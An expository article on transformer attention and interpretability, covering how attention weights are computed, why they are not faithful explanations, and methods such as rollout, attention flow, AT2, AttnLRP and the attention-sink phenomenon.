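# What attention reveals about generative models, and what these models learn from data

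## How attention works and what an explanation of it must show

Attention is the operation by which a neural network combines information from different parts of its input. It is the central component of the transformer, the design used in most current language models and many systems that generate images or model proteins. For each part of the input, the network computes numbers called attention weights, which determine how much that part draws on each of the others. Anyone with access to the model can read and plot these weights, and researchers have often treated the plots as explanations of why a model produced its output. Whether the plots are explanations depends on the other arithmetic in the attention operation, which is simple enough to follow by hand, and on what an explanation is required to show.

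### From text to a prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes the training task that most major models share. The model gives each token in a text a probability based on the tokens before it, and the product of these probabilities is the probability of the text. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make that product as large as possible on a large body of text. To write, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, selects one, appends it and repeats.

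The model keeps a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, at each token's position. The vector starts as a learned code for the token, and each layer of the model then adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel, because layers can pass information to later layers only through it. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward block, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at a position into probabilities for the next token.

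An attention block consists of several heads that run in parallel, each with its own learned matrices. The first transformer had eight heads per block, each working with vectors of 64 numbers computed from a residual stream of 512. Because each head adds its result to the stream, one can study its direct output separately from that of the other heads.

### The formula

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer and with it the form of attention that is still standard:

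$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Let $X$ be the table of residual stream vectors, with one row per position. A head multiplies $X$ by three learned matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, to get $Q$, $K$ and $V$. Row $i$ of $Q$ is the query of position $i$, which encodes what kind of information is relevant there. Row $j$ of $K$ is the key of position $j$, which encodes what kind of information is available there. Row $j$ of $V$ is the value of position $j$, the content it supplies to any position that attends to it. The transpose $K^{\top}$ is $K$ with its rows and columns swapped, so $QK^{\top}$ contains the dot product of every query with every key. Each query and key has $d$ entries.

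The attention score is a dot product divided by $\sqrt{d}$. The softmax function raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by the total for its row. The resulting attention weights are positive and sum to one for each position. Multiplying these weights by $V$ gives a weighted average of the values. A fourth matrix, $W_O$, converts this average back to the width of the residual stream.

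Attention divides the dot product of each query and key by $\sqrt{d}$ to help training. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d$. With $d = 64$, its standard deviation is 8, and differences of that size push nearly all the weight onto one position, which makes the gradients that drive learning tiny. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ brings the standard deviation back to 1.

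Models that generate text also need a causal mask. Before the softmax, the model sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, which makes its weight exactly zero. Without the mask, a model in training could copy the next token instead of predicting it.

Elhage and colleagues regroup the four matrices into two circuits. If $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the residual stream vectors at two positions, the score is $x_i W_Q W_K^{\top} x_j^{\top}/\sqrt{d}$, so the product $W_Q W_K^{\top}$, called the QK circuit, alone determines where the head attends. Position $j$ contributes $x_j W_V W_O$, scaled by its attention weight, so the product $W_V W_O$, called the OV circuit, determines what the head writes. Because the circuits are separate, in very small models with a single attention layer, a head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise that of "keep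 … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The QK circuit links "keep" with "in" and "at", and the OV circuit links "keep" with "mind" and "bay", but the head cannot tie a particular preposition to a particular noun. An attention map, the table of all of a head's weights, shows only the effect of the QK circuit.

### A weight is not a contribution

Suppose a position attends to three tokens, A, B and C, with scores 2, 1 and 0. To keep the arithmetic simple, let each value be a single number instead of a vector.

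| Token | Score | Weight | Value | Contribution (weight × value) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.665 | 0.1 | 0.067 |
| B | 1 | 0.245 | 3 | 0.734 |
| C | 0 | 0.090 | −1 | −0.090 |

The output is the sum of the last column, about 0.711. Token A has two thirds of the weight but supplies less than a tenth of the output, and nearly all of the output comes from B. Someone reading the attention map would wrongly identify A as the token that mattered.

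This happens in real models. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) studied BERT, an older language model that fills in blanked-out words, on 992 sequences from Wikipedia. They multiplied each attention weight by the vector that the OV circuit produces and measured the length of the result. Earlier work had found that BERT's heads place large weights on punctuation and on the separator token, a marker between passages. Measured by length, the contributions of these tokens were generally small. For the separator token, the rank correlation between the weight and the length of the OV vector was −0.69, so the two largely cancelled. (Current language models show a related pattern in attention sinks, positions that receive heavy attention whatever their meaning.) The same study found that BERT reduces the contribution of common words by shortening their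 vectors. A word's frequency rank had a correlation of 0.75 with vector length but only 0.06 with attention weight, so the weights show almost no sign of this effect.

Length is a better guide than weight, but still a rough one, because two long vectors can point in opposite directions and cancel, and a long vector can point in a direction that no later layer uses.

### What else the weights leave out

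Attention weights don't show what content a head moves, and they also don't show how much the vector at each position has mixed with information from other tokens. After one layer, the vector at the position of "bank" may already contain information from "river", and a head in layer ten that attends to this position may be collecting information from either word. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) reports that in BERT, the median contribution of a token to the vector at its own position was 30.6% after the first layer. The token was still the largest single contributor in the first three layers, but the mixing became strong after that. A high weight on a position is therefore weak evidence that the head is using information from the word at that position.

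Attention maps also omit the residual path, along which a position keeps its own vector while the heads add to it. In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) measured how much of an attention block's output comes from other positions. For BERT-base, the attention weights alone give an average of 97.1%. Using vector lengths lowers this to 85.2%, counting the residual path lowers it to 22.3%, and also including normalization, which rescales the vector, lowers it to 18.8%. Previous work had corrected for the residual path by assuming that it counts for half, which gives 48.6%, still far too high by this measure.

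The 18.8% figure may not apply to a model that writes text. BERT's training largely rewards it for reproducing the tokens it receives, so we would expect a strong path from each token to itself, whereas a next-token model has to use each token to predict a different one. The figure is also hard to reconcile with the 30.6%. Under the first measurement, other positions add little in a typical attention block, but under the second, a token supplies less than a third of its own vector after a single layer. The first method compares vector lengths inside attention blocks and ignores the MLP, while the second traces contributions back to the input tokens. Evidently, "contribution" has no single agreed meaning even for one well-studied model.

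Attention maps do not show the MLP blocks. These blocks transform what the heads deliver, and a small contribution from a head may greatly change an MLP's output. Elhage and colleagues left MLPs out of the models they analyzed, and called their limited progress on MLPs a major weakness of the work.

Lastly, an attention weight doesn't show why the score behind it was high or low. A score of 2 may come from one match between query and key worth 2, or from a match worth 5 and a mismatch worth −3. The softmax removes more information, because adding the same amount to every score in a row leaves the weights unchanged. In deeper layers, the reason may also lie earlier in the model, since the queries and keys depend on what earlier heads have written into the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues imagine running the model once, saving the attention weights, then running it again with those weights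 frozen. If the model has no MLPs and we ignore normalization, the output becomes a linear function of the tokens and is easy to divide among them. But this takes the weights as given, so it doesn't explain why the heads attended where they did.

### Why the maps looked like explanations

Attention predates the transformer. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, added it to a translation system that had previously encoded the whole source sentence in one fixed-length vector. With attention, the system computed a new weighted average over the source positions for each word it produced. The weights resembled a soft version of an alignment, the term translators and linguists already used for a table matching source words to their translations. When the system translated "European Economic Area" into French, which reverses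 the word order, the largest weights correctly followed the reversed order. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio interpreted the weights as showing which source positions mattered for each word, and reported that the alignments "agree well with our intuition". Vaswani and colleagues later listed "more interpretable models" as a possible side benefit of the transformer.

Even in translation, attention did not always pick out the matching source word. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) compared attention with the output of a conventional alignment program. From English to German, the most heavily weighted source word was the aligned one 77.2% of the time. From German to English the figure was only 14.9%, apparently because the weights were shifted by one position, yet translation quality was high in both directions. The paper offers no intuitive explanation for the shift, but notes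 that the vector at each source position already carried information about the whole sentence, so perhaps the neighbouring position served just as well. If so, even an accurate map of the weights was a poor guide to which source words the model was translating.

### Faithful and merely plausible explanations

The translation maps were persuasive because they matched what a bilingual reader would have done. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Faithfulness is the quality that matters for understanding a model. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. The judge would be better off with no explanation than with a convincing one that has nothing to do with how the system reached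 its prediction.

So asking people whether an explanation looks right cannot establish that it is faithful. People who knew enough about how the model works to judge would not need the explanation. Showing that users make better decisions with an explanation doesn't establish that it is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the system, even though every highlight would misrepresent what the system had used.

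One can test an explanation by erasing the parts of the input it marks as important and seeing whether the output changes, or by keeping only those parts and seeing whether the output stays the same. Such tests assume that the parts contribute independently of one another, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg describe without endorsing. They also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation simplifies the model and so will fail on some input, which makes counterexamples easy to find. It is more useful, they argue, to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input. That seems right, though it has proved hard to put into practice. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers still judge faithfulness by various proxies, whose results can differ between tasks and models. The 2019 dispute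 over attention as explanation was in large part about which proxy to accept.

### Ablation and steering

Erasing words is one form of ablation, which means removing or replacing part of a model or its input to see how the output changes. Attention heads can also be ablated. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026), a review of this work, describes two common methods. Zero ablation sets the head's output to zero. Mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over a dataset, which is less likely to give later layers a vector unlike any they received in training. BERT-base has 144 heads, so testing each one separately takes 144 experiments.

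Ablation gives causal evidence, which an attention map cannot, but the result depends on exactly what one removes. In the worked example, setting A's contribution to zero barely changes the output, from 0.711 to 0.644. Deleting A from the input raises the output to 1.92, because the softmax then splits all the weight between B and C, 0.731 to 0.269. So A added almost nothing itself, but it held the output down by taking weight that would otherwise have gone mostly to B. Both results are correct, and they show why the parts of an attention head can't be treated as independent. Ablation can also mislead when two heads do the same job, because removing either one may change little, and an experimenter who tests heads one at a time will conclude that neither matters.

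To steer a model, an experimenter adds or subtracts a direction in its internal vectors while it runs, and checks whether the output shifts as predicted. If a direction represents French, adding it should make the model more likely to write French. A successful test shows that the direction can influence the output, but not that the model relied on it for the original input. A very strong push can also produce odd behaviour that has little to do with normal operation. Ablation is a better test of whether the model needed something for a particular input, and the two methods work best together.

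### Features and sparse autoencoders

Steering requires a direction to steer, and individual entries of a vector are rarely good candidates. Elhage and colleagues note that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the residual stream carries the output of about 100 times as many neurons as it has dimensions. Many kinds of information therefore have to share the same entries. Researchers look instead for features, directions in a model's activations (its internal vectors) that stand for a recognisable property of the input, such as being in French or naming a city. A common tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder, a small separate network that learns to rewrite each activation vector $x$ as a sum

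$$x \approx b + \sum_k f_k\, u_k$$

where $b$ is a constant vector, the $u_k$ are the directions in a large learned dictionary, and $f_k$ is the strength of feature $k$ on this input. Training penalises both the error of the reconstruction and the amount of feature activity, so that only a few of the $f_k$ differ from zero at once. A person or another model then inspects the inputs on which a feature is strong and gives it a label. The label is at first only plausible, and it needs ablation or steering to back it up. The reconstruction also leaves an error, which may contain something the model uses. For attention, the attraction of the method is that queries and keys are both computed from the residual stream. With features in hand, one can ask which property at one position, paired with which property at another, produced a high score.

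## Do attention weights show which words an output depends on?

Language model researchers used to highlight the words with the largest attention weights and present them as the reason for a prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if the weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of how much each word matters, and very different weights should change the prediction. Neither held consistently in the models they tested. Later that year Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, reran some of the experiments and disputed the conclusions.

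### Shuffled and adversarial weights

The main models used a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word in both directions and produces a vector $h_t$ for each word. A single attention layer gives each word a weight $\alpha_t$, and a final layer computes the prediction from the weighted average $\sum_t \alpha_t h_t$. Jain and Wallace trained these models to classify the sentiment of film reviews (the SST and IMDB datasets), sort news articles and newsgroup posts by topic, find reports of drug side effects in tweets, and recognise diabetes or a type of anaemia from hospital discharge notes. They also trained models to answer questions about a passage and to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

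For each text, they ranked the words by attention weight and compared that ranking with two others. One used the gradient, which measures how fast the prediction changes when a word's input changes slightly while the attention weights stay fixed. The other used leave-one-out, which measures how much the prediction changes when a word is removed. Kendall's τ measures how closely two rankings agree, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. The last column below shows results for a simpler model that has no recurrent network and processes each word separately before averaging.

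| Task | Attention vs gradient, LSTM | Attention vs leave-one-out, LSTM | Attention vs gradient, simpler model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST, negative sentences | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| Newsgroups, baseball posts | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Anaemia, acute cases | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Diabetes, positive cases | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Questions on CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| bAbI questions needing two facts | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |

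The agreement is weak for the LSTM and much stronger for the simpler model. Jain and Wallace suspected that the recurrent network caused the difference. In the simpler model, the vector at a word's position contains information only about that word. In the LSTM, it may contain information from any word in the text, so a large weight on a position is weak evidence that the output depends on the word there. Transformer layers also mix information across positions.

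Jain and Wallace acknowledged that neither gradients nor leave-one-out measures importance perfectly. They also worried that the many irrelevant words in a long text add noise to the rankings and lower τ. But gradients and leave-one-out generally agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either, by more than 0.2 on average. Noise alone should have lowered all three correlations about equally.

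Next, they left the vectors $h_t$ unchanged and randomly shuffled the weights among positions, 100 times for each text. The prediction often barely changed, even when the original weights had been concentrated on a few words. In one negative film review, the model gave a large weight to "waste" and predicted a 0.01 probability that the review was positive. Shuffling the weights changed this probability by a median of 0.006.

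They also searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by at most 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for questions. They measured the difference using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets of weights and about 0.69 for sets that don't overlap. For many texts, they found weights with a divergence close to this maximum. In the film review, the adversarial weights emphasized "was" instead of "waste" and gave the same output of 0.01. The clearest exception was the diabetes task, where changing the weights on positive cases did change the output. This is probably because the model relies on a few words in the notes that almost determine the diagnosis.

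### What the adversarial weights prove

Wiegreffe and Pinter found the correlation results convincing and directed their criticism at the adversarial weights. A classifier with two possible answers reduces its whole input to a single number, and this leaves a lot of room. If $\theta$ is the vector of parameters in the final layer, the number is

$$\theta\cdot\sum_t \alpha_t h_t=\sum_t \alpha_t\,(\theta\cdot h_t)$$

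so any weights that give the same average of the quantities $\theta\cdot h_t$ give exactly the same prediction. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens. Its weights must sum to one and must produce the right average, which still leaves 177 directions in which they can vary. It would be surprising if a search found no alternatives.

Jain and Wallace also chose adversarial weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. In a real model, the attention layer computes the weights from the text, using parameters learned together with the rest of the network. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that a fair test has to look for a whole model that attends differently but makes the same predictions. They also objected that an explanation doesn't have to be the only possible one. They ran four tests on the two-class tasks.

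Wiegreffe and Pinter first tested whether the models needed attention at all. They trained versions that gave every position equal weight and compared F1 scores, a measure of accuracy that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. On the two news tasks, F1 fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934. The largest drop was on the diabetes task, from 0.775 to 0.706. If a model does nearly as well with equal weights as with learned ones, then similar results with shuffled weights aren't evidence against attention, so they dropped the news tasks from the later tests.

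The second test measured how much attention weights vary with the random starting point of training. Eight training runs of the same model gave similar weights on SST but rather different weights on texts about patients without diabetes. For those texts, finding very different adversarial weights is weaker evidence than it seemed that attention fails to show which words an output depends on.

For the third test, they took the attention weights from a trained LSTM and imposed them on a simple network that processes each word without seeing its neighbours. If the weights pick out informative words, they should help this network. The fourth test trained a complete adversarial model with a loss that rewards predictions close to the original model's and attention weights far from it:

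$$\text{loss}=\text{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)$$

Here TVD is the distance between the two models' predictions, KL measures how far apart their attention weights are, and $\lambda$ sets how much the difference in weights counts. The table gives the F1 score of the simple network with each set of weights, including those of an adversarial model.

| Weights given to the simple network | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
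|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Weights it learns itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Weights from the ordinary LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Weights from the adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The ordinary LSTM's weights beat equal weights on every task, and also beat the weights the simple network learned. This suggests the LSTM's weights carry information about which words matter for the task. The adversarial weights were mostly unhelpful, except on anaemia.

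On all four tasks, Wiegreffe and Pinter could train an adversarial model whose attention weights diverged from the original's by more than 0.4 on average while its F1 score stayed about the same. As they moved the weights further from the original's, the predictions usually began to drift, and at smaller divergences than the text-by-text search had suggested. On SST, though, they could increase the divergence almost as much as they liked with little drift.

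### What the dispute settled

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Both found that a classifier can reach the same prediction with different attention weights, and Jain and Wallace had already noted that the attention layer might be unlikely to produce their adversarial weights. The reply added good evidence that ordinary training usually puts weight on informative words.

But the reply's results also contain a strong case against reading weights as explanations. The adversarial IMDB model behind the 0.700 in the table reached an F1 score of 0.905 on the task, as good as the original, so its predictions would not have revealed that its attention map was misleading. Presumably the LSTM had gathered the relevant information at positions whose own words were uninformative. The simple network also tests only whether the weights mark words that are useful for the task, not whether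 the LSTM used those words. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the answer depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, and advised caution to anyone looking for a single faithful reading.

None of this work tested a transformer that writes text. The classifiers had one attention layer, just before the output, and produced one label. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small language model, has 1,024 heads in 32 layers and makes a new prediction for every token. The general lesson that one should check an attention map against what happens when the input changes still applies, but the correlations and F1 scores don't carry over. With a transformer, someone also has to combine many maps into one, a practical problem that the LSTM did not raise.

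### Attention rollout and attention flow

*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed two ways of doing this. Attention rollout treats each attention weight as the share of one position's information that comes from another, and traces these shares back through the layers to the input. In the example below, a two-layer model processes three tokens, and we have averaged the attention weights across the heads in each layer. Each row shows how one position divides its attention. The zeros above the diagonal come from the causal mask.

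$$A_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.8&0.2&0\\0.2&0.2&0.6\end{pmatrix}\qquad A_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.5&0.5&0\\0.1&0.8&0.1\end{pmatrix}$$

In the second layer, the third position gives 0.8 of its attention to the second. On the raw map, the second token looks like the one that matters. Rollout first allows for the residual path by averaging each map with the identity matrix:

$$\tilde A_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.4&0.6&0\\0.1&0.1&0.8\end{pmatrix}\qquad \tilde A_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.25&0.75&0\\0.05&0.4&0.55\end{pmatrix}$$

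It then multiplies the maps, with the later layer on the left. The third row of $\tilde A_2\tilde A_1$ gives the shares for the third position. For the first token, the calculation is

$$0.05\times 1+0.4\times 0.4+0.55\times 0.1=0.265$$

and the other two entries are 0.295 and 0.44. More than half of the first token's share, 0.16 of the 0.265, arrives by way of the second position, which had taken most of its attention in the first layer from the first token. The raw map of the second layer doesn't show this route.

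Attention flow uses the same adjusted maps but treats the entries as the capacities of pipes. An input token's score is the most that could flow between it and the final position without exceeding any pipe's capacity. In the example, the route from the third position through the second to the first token can carry 0.4, since both of its pipes have capacity 0.4. The direct route through the first position adds 0.05, and the route through the third adds 0.1, so the first token scores 0.55. The second scores 0.5 and the third 0.55. The scores need not sum to one, because each token's flow is calculated separately and can use the same pipes.

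So, given the same two maps, rollout ranks the second token above the first, and flow does the reverse. *In Transformer We Trust?*, a review by Mondal and Jagtap (2026), reports that both methods correlated better with model predictions than raw attention did. Rollout tended to give sharper maps, while flow spread the credit more widely.

Both methods assume that an attention weight measures how much information moves. Like the raw weights, they therefore ignore the size of the value vectors (the next section describes a correction), cancellation between contributions, and the MLP blocks. Because they average the heads, they also count a head that copies an answer the same as one that does nothing useful. They also assume an equal split between attention and the residual path, which, according to Kobayashi and colleagues' measurements, gives other positions far too large a share in BERT.

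A further limitation, which matters more for generated text, is that rollout and flow produce one map for each position, whatever output we ask about. If a language model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, the map is the same for both words, though different parts of the prompt may favour each. Mondal and Jagtap report the same problem in image classifiers, where rollout can highlight both animals in a picture when we ask about only one.

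### The case for saliency methods

In *The Elephant in the Interpretability Room* (2020), Bastings and Filippova argued that researchers should use saliency methods instead of trying to make attention a better explanation. People who use attention as an explanation usually want to know which input tokens mattered most to a prediction, and the intended user is usually a developer who needs a faithful answer. Saliency methods are designed for this purpose. They score each input token by its effect on a particular output, using gradients, deletions or rules that trace the output back through the network. They take account of the whole computation between input and output, while attention weights describe one step inside it. On this view, attention became popular as an explanation largely because it happens to supply one number per token.

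The argument is convincing against raw attention weights, but it doesn't establish which saliency method to use. The choice matters because a gradient describes the effect of a very small change to a token, which can differ greatly from the effect of removing it. Saliency methods can also require a lot of computation, since deletion needs a new run of the model for each change. If attention weights could predict the results of such deletions, they would still be useful as a faster substitute.

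In *Attention Cannot Be an Explanation* (2022), Akula and Zhu studied whether attention maps increased people's trust in a model and reliance on it. They considered tasks on which attention weights agree well with measures of importance, which gives attention its best chance, and concluded that it failed as an explanation even there. Users' reactions can't settle whether an explanation is faithful, but the result weakens the case for showing attention maps to help users, whether or not the maps are faithful.

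### Tracing an answer to passages in the prompt

People often give a language model a set of documents and ask a question about them, and they may want to know which passage the answer came from. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) says that a passage influenced an answer if removing the passage makes the model less likely to produce the same answer.

The direct approach is to remove random subsets of the passages, record the answer's probability each time, and fit a score for each passage so that a constant plus the scores of the remaining passages predicts that probability well. Removing subsets can detect influence that removing one passage at a time misses. Suppose two passages both state the answer, and the model gives it probability 0.9 if at least one is present and 0.1 if neither is. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so leave-one-out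 gives both a score of zero. If we keep each passage with probability one half, the answer's probability averages 0.9 when the first passage is present and 0.5 when it is absent. The same is true of the second, so a linear fit gives each passage a score of 0.4. The fit predicts 0.3 when both are missing, where the true value is 0.1, because a sum can't represent the fact that either passage is enough.

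This takes at least 32 runs of the model for each new answer to work well. Cohen-Wang and colleagues reduce the cost with a method called AT2, which uses attention weights to predict what the ablations would show. The score of passage $s$ is

$$\tau(s)=\sum_{\ell,h}\theta_{\ell h}\,a_{\ell h}(s)$$

where $a_{\ell h}(s)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to the passage, summed over the passage's tokens and averaged over the tokens of the answer. The coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$ says how far to trust that head. Averaging all heads, the usual approach, amounts to setting every coefficient to the same value.

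To learn the coefficients, they ran 32 random ablations on each of 2,000 training examples, for 64,000 runs in total. Each ablation removed each context token with probability one half, by preventing all heads from attending to it. They then adjusted the coefficients to maximize the correlation between the summed scores of the remaining tokens and the answer's rescaled probability. A developer does this once per model. After that, scoring a new answer requires only its attention weights.

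In one example, the model Phi-3.5-mini had to find a player's shortest field goal in a football report. It answered 21 yards and added that he had kicked three field goals, of 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head in layer 19 attended strongly to those three distances in the report, while two other heads attended to apparently unrelated words. Averaging the heads gave the highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token. AT2 and the ablation method both highlighted tokens related to the statement.

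The main evaluation covered Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini on news summaries and three question-answering datasets, with 400 examples from each. One test removed the five highest-scoring sources and measured the drop in the log-probability of the answer. The other removed random sets of sources and measured the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects. AT2 beat both averaged attention and a gradient method, and performed about as well as fitting new scores to each answer by removing sources many times. It worked nearly as well when its coefficients came from a general set of instructions instead of the task at hand. Results were similar when AT2 traced the final answers of a third model, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, to sentences in the reasoning that the model writes before it answers.

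AT2 is also fast, taking less than half the time of one run of the model even when it has to recompute attention weights that the software didn't save. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested it on HotpotQA, where each question depends on two passages among many irrelevant ones. They kept only the passages with the highest AT2 scores and asked the question again. This improved the answers more than choosing passages by averaged attention or by 32 ablations per question.

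This is the best evidence that attention weights can show what an output depends on, but it supports a narrower claim than the one Jain and Wallace attacked. The weights become informative only after ablations have shown which heads to trust, and those heads differ between models. In Phi-3.5-mini the large coefficients are mostly in the middle layers, while in Llama-3.1-8B they are spread more evenly. The comparison with gradients also favours AT2 somewhat, because AT2 was trained on the kind of ablation used in the tests and the gradient method was not. The result still counts against any general claim that saliency methods beat attention, although the gradient method tested was a simple one.

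Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that AT2 misses interactions between tokens in the prompt. It also shares rollout's difficulty with "cat" and "dog", because heads gather information relevant to several possible next tokens, including those the model didn't output. A high score also doesn't guarantee that a citation is correct, because a passage can influence a model to make a claim that the passage doesn't support.

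### Following relevance backwards

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, use a saliency method, as Bastings and Filippova recommended. Their method extends an older one called layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP. LRP starts from the score of one output token and divides it among the parts of the layer below, then repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the input. As *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains, the total stays the same at each layer. In a simple linear layer, where an output is a sum of terms, each input receives a share of the score in proportion to its term. Early versions for transformers applied these rules only inside the attention blocks and skipped the MLP blocks.

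Attention is harder to divide up, because each contribution is a weight multiplied by a value, and both depend on the input. In the previous section's example, token B contributed 0.734, with a weight of 0.245 and a value of 3. An earlier variant, CP-LRP, treats the weight as a constant and assigns all of the 0.734 to B's value. AttnLRP assigns half to the value and half to the weight, then passes the weight's half back through the softmax to the queries and keys that produced it. In principle this is an improvement, because a method that holds the weights constant can't detect that token A lowered the output by taking weight from B.

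*AttnLRP* presents its method as the first to attribute an output faithfully to both the inputs and the internal vectors of a transformer with about as much computation as a single backward pass, the computation that produces gradients. In tests on Llama 2, Flan-T5 and image transformers, the method was more faithful than the alternatives. Cohen-Wang and colleagues measured a backward pass as taking more than eight times as long as AT2. But AttnLRP needs no training, and it can explain "cat" and "dog" separately.

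*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025), however, later found that CP-LRP, which ignores how the weights arose, agreed better with leave-one-out than AttnLRP did. One explanation is that AttnLRP's rule for passing relevance back through the softmax introduces more error than it removes. Leave-one-out is also an imperfect standard because of the weakness described above when two words do the same job. Still, accounting for more of the attention operation evidently doesn't guarantee a better prediction of what happens when a word is deleted.

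*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) includes AttnLRP in a more recent comparison, which ranks attention heads and MLP blocks instead of passages. It scores each method by how well the method's top-ranked components preserve the model's performance on their own. On all ten tests, AttnLRP scored slightly lower than integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one. The two were closest on a simple test of subject–verb agreement (1.09 against 1.10) and furthest apart on arithmetic with hours (0.72 against 0.91). Multiplying each input by its gradient, a simpler method, scored only 0.14 on the four arithmetic tests, where AttnLRP scored between 0.72 and 1.19. Finding important components is a different task from finding important passages, but these results give no reason to treat AttnLRP as the standard for judging other methods.

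### An attempt to read relations from attention maps

Some researchers use attention maps more ambitiously, to find out which relations between words a model represents. In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) wanted to study abstraction this way. For instance, if a head attends from "Labradoodle" to "dog", one might conclude that it has learned that a Labradoodle is a kind of dog. The team collected the maps of all heads and layers for short sentences and simple prompts, plotted them, traced the strongest connections, and compared these with the expected relations between the words. This was the standard procedure, and they meant to build on it.

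They gave up after two checks. They first compared the vector at each position with the vector of the token that had started there. By the middle layers the two were much less similar, so a connection between two positions no longer clearly represented a connection between two words. They then shuffled the token vectors, added noise to the attention scores or swapped positions, and the maps still looked linguistically structured. If a map looks meaningful even when the input is scrambled, its appearance is poor evidence that the model represents the relation someone sees in it.

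The paper gives no figures for either check and doesn't name the models it tested, so it is hard to say how far the failure extends. The first check also proves less than it seems to. If a layer adds to a token's vector another vector of the same length at a right angle to it, the cosine similarity with the original falls from 1 to 0.71, but the original is still there in full and later layers can read it. An MLP block can cause such a drop without any mixing between words. In the second check, the maps of some heads should survive a shuffling of the words because those heads attend by position, for example always to the previous token. Reporting how many heads kept their patterns, and how much noise it took to destroy them, would have been more informative.

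The failure applies to Abdelhalim and colleagues' procedure, in which a person looks at a map, recognises a relation and attributes it to the model. It doesn't show that attention weights in deeper layers carry no information about the input. AT2 uses attention heads throughout Llama-3.1-8B and predicts the effect of removing particular words fairly accurately, which would be hard to explain if those weights had lost all connection with the words at their positions.

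## Why language models attend so heavily to the first token

Many attention heads in language models give most of their weight to the first token, whatever the text is about. This token is often just a marker for the start of the text, yet it is the most common attention sink. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, cite a measurement by Qiu and colleagues on a model with 15 billion parameters. Averaged over all layers, 46.7% of its attention went to the first token, and in one layer the figure was 83%. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, found that the first token received an average weight of 0.563 in layers 4 to 11 of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. They averaged over attention from tokens in the second half of 40-token texts, where an even split would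 give the first token less than 0.05.

If attention weights were explanations, the start marker would be the most important token in almost every text.

### The discovery in streaming models

Xiao and colleagues named the attention sink in 2023 while trying to make language models run efficiently on endless streams of text. While generating text, a model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a cache to avoid recomputing them. The cache grows with the text, and an obvious way to save memory is to keep only the most recent tokens. As Rizwan and colleagues recount, this works until the first few tokens drop out of the cache. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error for which lower is better, then rises by orders of magnitude. Keeping four initial tokens along with the recent ones brings it back down.

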